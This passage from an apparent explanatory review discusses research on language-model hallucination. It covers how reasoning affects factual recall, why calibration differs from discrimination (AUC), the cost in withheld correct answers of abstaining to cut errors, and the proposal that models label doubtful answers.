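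Training affects how well a model uses the extra steps. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early studies of models without reasoning training found no benefit from filler text. Even reasoning models may not retrieve stored knowledge well by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that an instruction to think step by step, which these models don't need for mathematics, improved their recall. Reinforcement learning improved recall further, but it changes the model's parameters, so it is not an output-only remedy.

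### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A system that declines when it is unsure can avoid the calibration bound, but it must be able to identify which answers to withhold. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) stress in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that good calibration is not enough for this. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong.

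The important property is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC. In the studies reviewed, AUC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, where 0.5 would be chance. Many of those results come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

Yona and colleagues simulated this for a model that gets 25% of questions wrong. With a discrimination of 0.71, reducing errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. The 5% appears to be a share of all questions asked. If so, out of 100 questions, the system would answer about 36 correctly and five wrongly and decline the other 59, so about one in eight of its answers would still be false. With a discrimination of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of the right answers. The loss would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher, which the researchers say no current method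 reaches on questions that require this kind of knowledge.

They conjecture, but have not proved, that models may never separate truth from error perfectly. The limit may vary between tasks. Classifiers reading LLaVA's internal states detected hallucinated objects almost perfectly, but the evidence was in the image. For a question about an obscure birthday, the model may contain nothing that distinguishes the right date from a wrong one.

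Extra reasoning does not necessarily solve this problem. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucinations or made models less likely to decline to answer. This is compatible with the gains in recall, because reasoning can help a model find a stored fact and can also make it more likely to answer when it has stored none.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models keep doubtful answers but label them as doubtful. This requires a model to recognise its own uncertainty, which is easier than recognising its errors. A model that would give five different birthdays for the same person in five attempts can detect that inconsistency without knowing the right date. A false answer labelled as doubtful is still false, but the label gives the reader a reason to check it. Labels would not help with mistakes that the model makes confidently and consistently. Yona and colleagues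 expect those mistakes to decline only as models acquire more knowledge.
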